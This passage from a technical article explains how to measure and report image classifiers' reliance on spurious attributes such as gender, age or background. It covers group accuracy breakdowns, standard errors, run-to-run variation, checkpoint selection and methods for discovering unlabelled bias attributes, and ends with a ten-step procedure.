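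Wang and Lu's ERM models also depend much less on the cues than Alavi's. Worst-group accuracy is 45.8% for their ResNet-50 alone, compared with 20.0% for the same architecture in Alavi's study. Wang and Lu trained for 30 passes instead of 100 and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which may account for much of the difference.

Testing whether an attribute can be read from a network's internal features, as some researchers do instead, does not reliably show whether the network uses it. After Wang and Lu used an existing method to erase an attribute from the features, a simple classifier could identify it only 50.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Yet 0.28 of the cue's effect on the prediction remained. Conversely, Achara and colleagues cite work on clinical models that encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair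 predictions.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

A breakdown alone shows how accurate a model is for each combination of attributes, apart from sampling error. It can show that a face classifier works badly for old men with high cheekbones, which matters to them whatever the cause. To say that the classifier uses their gender or age, a developer needs the controls above or a swap. A swap that passes its checks shows whether changing the attribute changes the answer, and for what share of the tested images. If no answers change, the developer still has to measure the score and swap several attributes together before concluding that the model ignores the attribute.

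No test of this kind can decide which feature ought to define the class. Alavi proves this for a case with two features, such as a bird's shape and its background, that both predict the label in training. If one person defines the class by shape and another by background, they will give opposite labels to every picture in which the two features conflict. A classifier that scores 80% on those pictures by one definition scores 20% by the other, and the training data fit both definitions equally well. The choice is obvious for birds but not for a smile that lifts the cheekbones, so a swap that removes the smile may change the classifier's answer for a good reason.

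## How should a breakdown be run and reported when images and labels are scarce?

A group accuracy is an estimate from the test pictures that the group happens to contain, and the rarest groups often contain few. If a group has n pictures and the classifier's true accuracy on pictures of that kind is a, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

The CelebA test set has 180 blond men. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 180), or 3.7 points, so another 180 blond men could easily have given 43% or 57%. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points.

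Differences at the top of a results table are often smaller than this. In the CelebA comparison by Kim and colleagues, the worst-group accuracies of the five best methods range from 88.8% to 89.8%. If blond men are the worst group, that one-point spread equals about two images.

Two models tested on the same pictures allow a sharper comparison, because only the pictures on which they disagree matter. Suppose that model A alone is right on 14 of the 180 men and model B alone on 6. The difference is 8 / 180 = 4.4 points, with a standard error of

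√(14 + 6 − 8² / 180) / 180 = 2.5 points

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give about 3.3 points at accuracies near 90%.

The first formula fails when a classifier makes no errors in a group, because the standard error is then zero however few images the group has. Exact binomial limits avoid this. Alavi used them to audit image edits and found that 50 edits without a failure were still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

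### Error in the average and the minimum

If the groups contain different pictures, the errors in their accuracies are independent, and the standard error of the mean over K groups is

√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + … + a_K(1 − a_K)/n_K) / K

Each term is divided by its group's size, so one very small group can account for almost the whole sum. The table shows the formula applied to Alavi's ERM model on CelebA, with hair colour as the class.

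| Group | Test images | Accuracy (%) | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, female | 9,767 | 96.2 | 0.3% |
| Not blond, male | 7,535 | 99.4 | 0.1% |
| Blond, female | 2,480 | 85.3 | 3.5% |
| Blond, male | 180 | 44.8 | 96.1% |

The Unbiased average is 81.4%, with a standard error of 0.95 points. Doubling the number of blond men would lower the standard error to 0.68 points, while doubling all the other groups would hardly change it. A limited budget for new test images is therefore best spent on the smallest group.

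Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in all eight UrbanCars groups, and each group has 125 test images, the standard error in each group is 2.7 points and the lowest of the eight scores will be about 86% on average. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference of about four points between the worst group and the rest.

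### Variation between training runs

Papers usually report a standard deviation over training runs beside each score. This standard deviation leaves out sampling error because every run uses the same test pictures. The ERM model in Alavi's UrbanCars experiment has a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three runs, but a score of 20% on 125 pictures has a standard error of 3.6 points.

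Sometimes results vary so much between runs that the mean represents none of them. On MultiCelebA, Kim and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 64.4% for DebiAN in GG, with a standard deviation of 30.4 points over three runs. They conclude that DebiAN partly removes the age bias but keeps the gender bias, citing its higher scores in GG and GC and its lower ones in CG and CC.

The same row gives an in-distribution accuracy of 66.8% with a standard deviation of 34.1. No run can score above 100%, so these figures require at least one run below about 32%, far worse than guessing. The next table compares the published row with three invented runs, one that behaves exactly like ERM and two that give every face the same answer.

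| Group | DebiAN, mean | Invented runs, mean | DebiAN, standard deviation | Invented runs, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 64.4 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| GC | 63.6 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| CG | 49.8 | 52.7 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| CC | 45.5 | 39.7 | 13.2 | 17.9 |

The invented runs include no debiasing, yet their means and standard deviations are close to the published ones. This doesn't prove that DebiAN failed in this way, but readers can't tell from the row which bias the method removed. Separate results for the three runs would have shown this.

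Three runs are too few. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

The Unbiased average can also hide variation between runs. DFR's four group accuracies on MultiCelebA have standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.6 points, but the standard deviation of their average is only 0.6. If the groups had varied independently, it would have been about 2.0. Runs that did better in some groups must have done worse in others, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

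### How fast the groups multiply

Each additional attribute doubles the number of groups. The table assumes that each attribute has its guiding value in 95% of the training images and that the attributes are independent within each class. The last column gives the size of a two-class test set with 100 images in every class-by-attribute group.

| Attributes | Groups | Training images per expected "all conflicting" image | Balanced test set |
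|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 160,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 million | 6,400 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 million | 12,800 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.28 billion | 25,600 |
| 8 | 256 | 25.6 billion | 51,200 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 billion | 102,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.24 trillion | 204,800 |

Real attributes often occur together, so groups shrink more slowly as attributes are added. In MultiCelebA, about 47 of the 150 training faces in CC also conflict on the third attribute, the slightly open mouth. A 5% conflict rate would have left seven or eight.

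Adding attributes changes the Unbiased average even when the model stays the same. The rows of these MultiCelebA results from Kim and colleagues differ only in how the test faces are grouped.

| Attributes in the breakdown | GroupDRO, average | GroupDRO, all conflicting | Proposed method, average | Proposed method, all conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 78.4 | 70.0 |
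| 4 | 62.3 | 29.6 | 65.8 | 43.1 |

The proposed method's average falls 17 points because the finer grouping gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. Two Unbiased averages are comparable only if they use the same list of attributes.

### What to report when groups are empty

Averaging over only the groups that have images is misleading, because the empty groups are usually the hardest. If MultiCelebA had no CC test faces, ERM's average would rise from 66.2% over all four groups to 81.9% over the other three.

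Coarser groupings still have enough images. Suppose a developer has 20,000 ordinary test images and ten independent attributes, each with a 95% guiding share. For each attribute, about 630 images will conflict on that attribute alone. These ten single-conflict groups show which attribute lowers accuracy by itself, but a classifier that follows the majority of several cues will score well on all of them.

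Tables for pairs of attributes catch some of these failures. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, and each pair has about 50 pictures in which both attributes conflict with the label, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points at 50% accuracy. The other eight attributes still mostly agree with the label in these pictures, so they can hide a failure that occurs only when three attributes conflict with it.

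The developer can also sort the pictures by how many attributes conflict, whichever they are:

| Conflicts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected images | 11,975 | 6,302 | 1,493 | 210 | 19 |

Grouping images by their number of conflicts shows how quickly accuracy falls as that number rises, with usable figures up to three conflicts, but it does not show which attributes are responsible. The three groupings complement one another and fit on one page.

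If a program can edit the attributes exactly, it can create images for the empty groups, and it may not have to make every combination. On the cat and dog pictures with four added shortcuts, Alavi measured how each single change moved each picture's score, and used this to predict accuracy in the groups with several conflicts. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in group accuracy. Nobody has shown that this works on faces, where edits are less clean.

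### When to split by class

Pooling the classes doubles the number of images per score in a two-class task, but it can average a good result with a bad one. In the 2026 rerun of UrbanCars, ERM's 37.1% accuracy in the pooled CC group is the average of about 20% for one class and about 54% for the other. The standard error of that 34-point difference is about six points, so chance does not explain it.

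| Method | Lowest pooled group | Worst class-by-attribute group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| EIIL | 42.1 | 25.1 | 17.0 |
| Sebra | 68.7 | 60.3 | 8.4 |
| JTT | 75.7 | 71.2 | 4.5 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 84.3 | 80.5 | 3.8 |
| DFR, both labels | 89.4 | 86.9 | 2.5 |
| PEEL | 95.2 | 94.1 | 1.1 |

For the last few methods, the difference is no larger than expected from the downward bias of a minimum. ERM and EIIL are each usually wrong on a class, which the pooled score does not show.

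A developer should split each group's results by class when one kind of error is worse than the other, as a missed disease is worse than a false alarm. A split is also necessary if the model may favour one class, or if the same attribute value is guiding for both. With fewer than about 50 images per class in a group, the separate scores are too noisy to rank models, but printing the counts of right and wrong answers is easy and lets readers combine them.

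### Checking the G and C labels

The guiding value is the most common one in the class, so it can change from sample to sample when two values are almost equally common. Among the CelebA training faces that are not blond, 51.7% are women and 48.3% are men. In about one in seven random samples of 1,000 such faces, men would outnumber women, and every face that is not blond would change its letter.

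With women as the guiding value for both hair colours, Alavi's ERM model scores about 19 points higher on the guiding group than on the conflicting one. With men as the guiding value for faces that are not blond, the difference is about 22 points. The Unbiased average is 81.4% either way, because it averages the same four accuracies.

For a two-valued attribute and two classes, a more stable rule is to call a value guiding for the class where it makes up a larger share of the images than in the other class. Men make up 48.3% of the faces that are not blond and 5.7% of the blond ones, so male is the guiding value for "not blond", as it is under Nam and colleagues' older definition.

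Dividing an attribute's values into guiding and conflicting is too coarse when the attribute has many values. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use coloured digits with five classes and five colours, where a complete failure on one colour could lower a class's conflicting score by only a quarter. If ten values are almost equally common, the guiding one may cover barely a tenth of the class, and the division means very little. The report should therefore give the guiding value's share of each class.

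Some attributes are not correlated with the class. If 7% of the people in each class wear glasses, "no glasses" is the guiding value for both classes, and the conflicting group contains everyone who wears glasses. Accuracy in that group may be low only because glasses hide part of the face. Accuracy with and without glasses is still worth reporting, but a gap between the two is not evidence of a spurious correlation.

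### How the choice of model changes the result

Training produces many candidate models, one for each checkpoint under each setting, and the rule for choosing among them affects the final figures. Kim and colleagues varied the number of training steps between adjustments of the group weights in their method. The best figure in each of the last three columns is in bold.

| Steps between adjustments | GG | GC | CG | CC | Lowest of the four | Unbiased average |
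|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 81.2 | **83.0** |
| 10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 81.8 | 83.0 | **81.8** | 82.9 |
| 30 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 82.6 | **85.0** | 79.3 | 82.7 |

Three reasonable criteria lead to three different settings. The Unbiased average is nearly the same for all three, although accuracy in CC rises by more than four points from the first row to the last and accuracy in GG falls by almost five. A developer who chooses a setting by the average is therefore not deciding how to trade accuracy in one group against accuracy in the other.

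Choosing the checkpoint by worst-group accuracy can raise the reported score without any change in training. Alavi reports that Sebra's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 60.3% (standard deviation 12.5 points) at the end of training, and 67.7% (standard deviation 5.6 points) when each run was stopped at its best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. The Unbiased average, calculated from the published gaps, rose by only about 1.5 points.

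The same selection rule should apply to every method in a table. Kim and colleagues tuned every method except ERM by worst-group accuracy on MultiCelebA, which may account for part of ERM's deficit.

A developer who has labels for only one attribute can pick the wrong model. Suppose a developer with only background labels compares JTT and GroupDRO from the 2026 UrbanCars experiment, and picks the one with the higher accuracy on its worse background type. If objects appear as often in the validation images as in training, JTT wins by 90% to 88%. If the validation images are balanced for objects, GroupDRO wins by 86% to 83%. GroupDRO is also better by the full breakdown, with 84.3% in CC against JTT's 75.7%. Developers seldom have a validation set balanced for attributes they cannot label, so the first result is more likely in practice.

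Sampling error also affects checkpoint selection, because the best of many noisy validation scores is partly due to luck. Garg and colleagues allow for this in their method, which sorts images into the branches of a tree and adds levels only while the lowest branch accuracy stays within 1.96 standard errors of the best so far. With 125 images and 90% accuracy, that tolerance is 5.3 percentage points. Checkpoints within that distance of the best are effectively tied, and the developer can use the Unbiased average to choose between them.

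### Attributes that nobody has labelled

A breakdown covers only the attributes someone thought of. Several methods try to find others by looking for sets of images on which the classifier does badly.

The tree of Garg and colleagues uses the simplest signal: images the model classifies correctly during training go to an "easy" branch, and errors go to a "hard" one. On Waterbirds, 82.2% of the landbirds on water went to the hard landbird branch, and on CelebA, 73.3% of the blond men went to the hard blond branch. But 25.8% of the blond women did not go to the easy blond branch. If most of them went to the hard one, they would outnumber the men there by about five to one, and a developer looking through it would not easily guess that gender was the problem. These tests also had only one bias attribute per dataset.

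DebiAN searches for groups with a second network, the discoverer. For images of one class, the discoverer gives each image a probability of belonging to group 1 or group 2, and training pushes it to make this difference as large as possible:

difference = | mean confidence in the right class, group 1 − mean confidence in the right class, group 2 |

One network sorts the images into groups, and a penalty stops it from putting them all into one group. The classifier then trains with extra weight on the group where it performs worse. Training alternates between the two networks.

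Li and colleagues measured how accurately the discoverer separated guiding from conflicting images on Multi-Color MNIST. Early in training, its accuracy was about 60% to 70% for both colours, where guessing gives 50%. The corresponding network in LfF scored 100% for the left colour and 50% for the right, so it had detected only the left-colour shortcut.

DebiAN's figures then gradually fell to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's progress, which leaves less bias to find. This can only be part of the reason, because the finished classifier still scored 95.6% in GC, 76.5% in CG and 16.0% in CC. The discoverer no longer identified either colour, although both still had a large effect. The penalty may contribute, since it favours groups of equal size and conflicting images are rare. The method also handles only attributes with two values or a continuous scale.

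Other methods look for several groups at once. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) splits a classifier's image features into components using partial least squares, which finds directions in one set of numbers that vary together with another set. Here the second set comes from the classifier, which directs the search towards the classifier's weaknesses. A vision-language model then describes each component in words. These descriptions are useful suggestions, but a developer still has to label images and measure accuracy before treating a component as a bias attribute.

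Chakraborty and colleagues cluster heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the prediction, and use the clusters in place of attribute labels. On UrbanCars, ERM's combined gap was −69.0 points. Retraining the last layer with these clusters narrowed it to −30.7, and retraining with the true labels for both attributes narrowed it to −14.2. The heatmap clusters gave about 70% of the improvement achieved with the true labels. Clusters of the network's features, from an older method called GEORGE, gave about 10%.

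In a variant of PEEL, Alavi compares the images that a model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. Half of the UrbanCars validation images have an unusual background and half have an unusual object, but among the images the model got wrong or nearly wrong, both shares were between 73% and 80%. The method uses language models to turn the differences between the two sets into hypotheses, then tests them with edited images. It confirmed both the background and the object as shortcuts in all three runs, but it had the advantage of choosing from a short list of edits that included the right ones. Even under the more lenient of two scoring rules, only about two-thirds of the confirmed descriptions named a true shortcut.

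*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) starts from one attribute that the developer has already labelled, although its title suggests a search for several unknown ones. The method builds on the same team's earlier comparison of three models and sorts the images into eight recurring spatial patterns. In one CelebA pattern, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, eight showed blond hair, and the model misclassified nine. Across five datasets, the 20% of test images that the patterns marked as riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. The patterns help a developer decide which images to inspect first, but they do not reveal an attribute that nobody has named.

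Most of the direct evidence for finding two unlabelled attributes at once comes from coloured digits and assembled images of cars. A developer with ordinary photographs should use these methods to suggest candidate attributes and spend the labelling budget on the test set, where a few hundred labels are often enough to confirm or reject a candidate.

### A procedure

1. List the suspected attributes. For each class, record the guiding value and its share of the training images. If an attribute has no link with the class, report accuracy by value and leave it out of the G and C scheme.
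2. Look through the model's errors on held-out images, with a discovery method if one is available, and add the most plausible new attributes to the list.
3. Label the test images and count them in every class-by-attribute group before computing any accuracy. Add images to the smallest groups first. A group of 100 has a standard error of at most five points, and a group of 625 at most two.
4. Set aside separate validation images. Write down the rule for choosing settings and checkpoints, including the labels it needs, and apply it to ERM as well.
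5. Train each method at least five times and keep the group accuracies of every run.
6. Compute accuracy for each class within each group, then average the classes to get GG, GC, CG and CC. Print the number of images and an interval beside each score.
7. Add the Unbiased average, in-distribution accuracy and the worst class-by-attribute accuracy. Recompute the average from the printed scores, since published tables contain averages that do not match their own rows.
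8. Mark groups with fewer than about 20 images as unmeasured, and do not call the mean of the remaining groups an Unbiased average. Report single conflicts, pairs and the number of conflicts instead.
9. Compare two models by the test images on which they disagree, and call the result a tie if the difference is within two standard errors.
10. Run attribute swaps on a sample of images before blaming a low score on the attribute.
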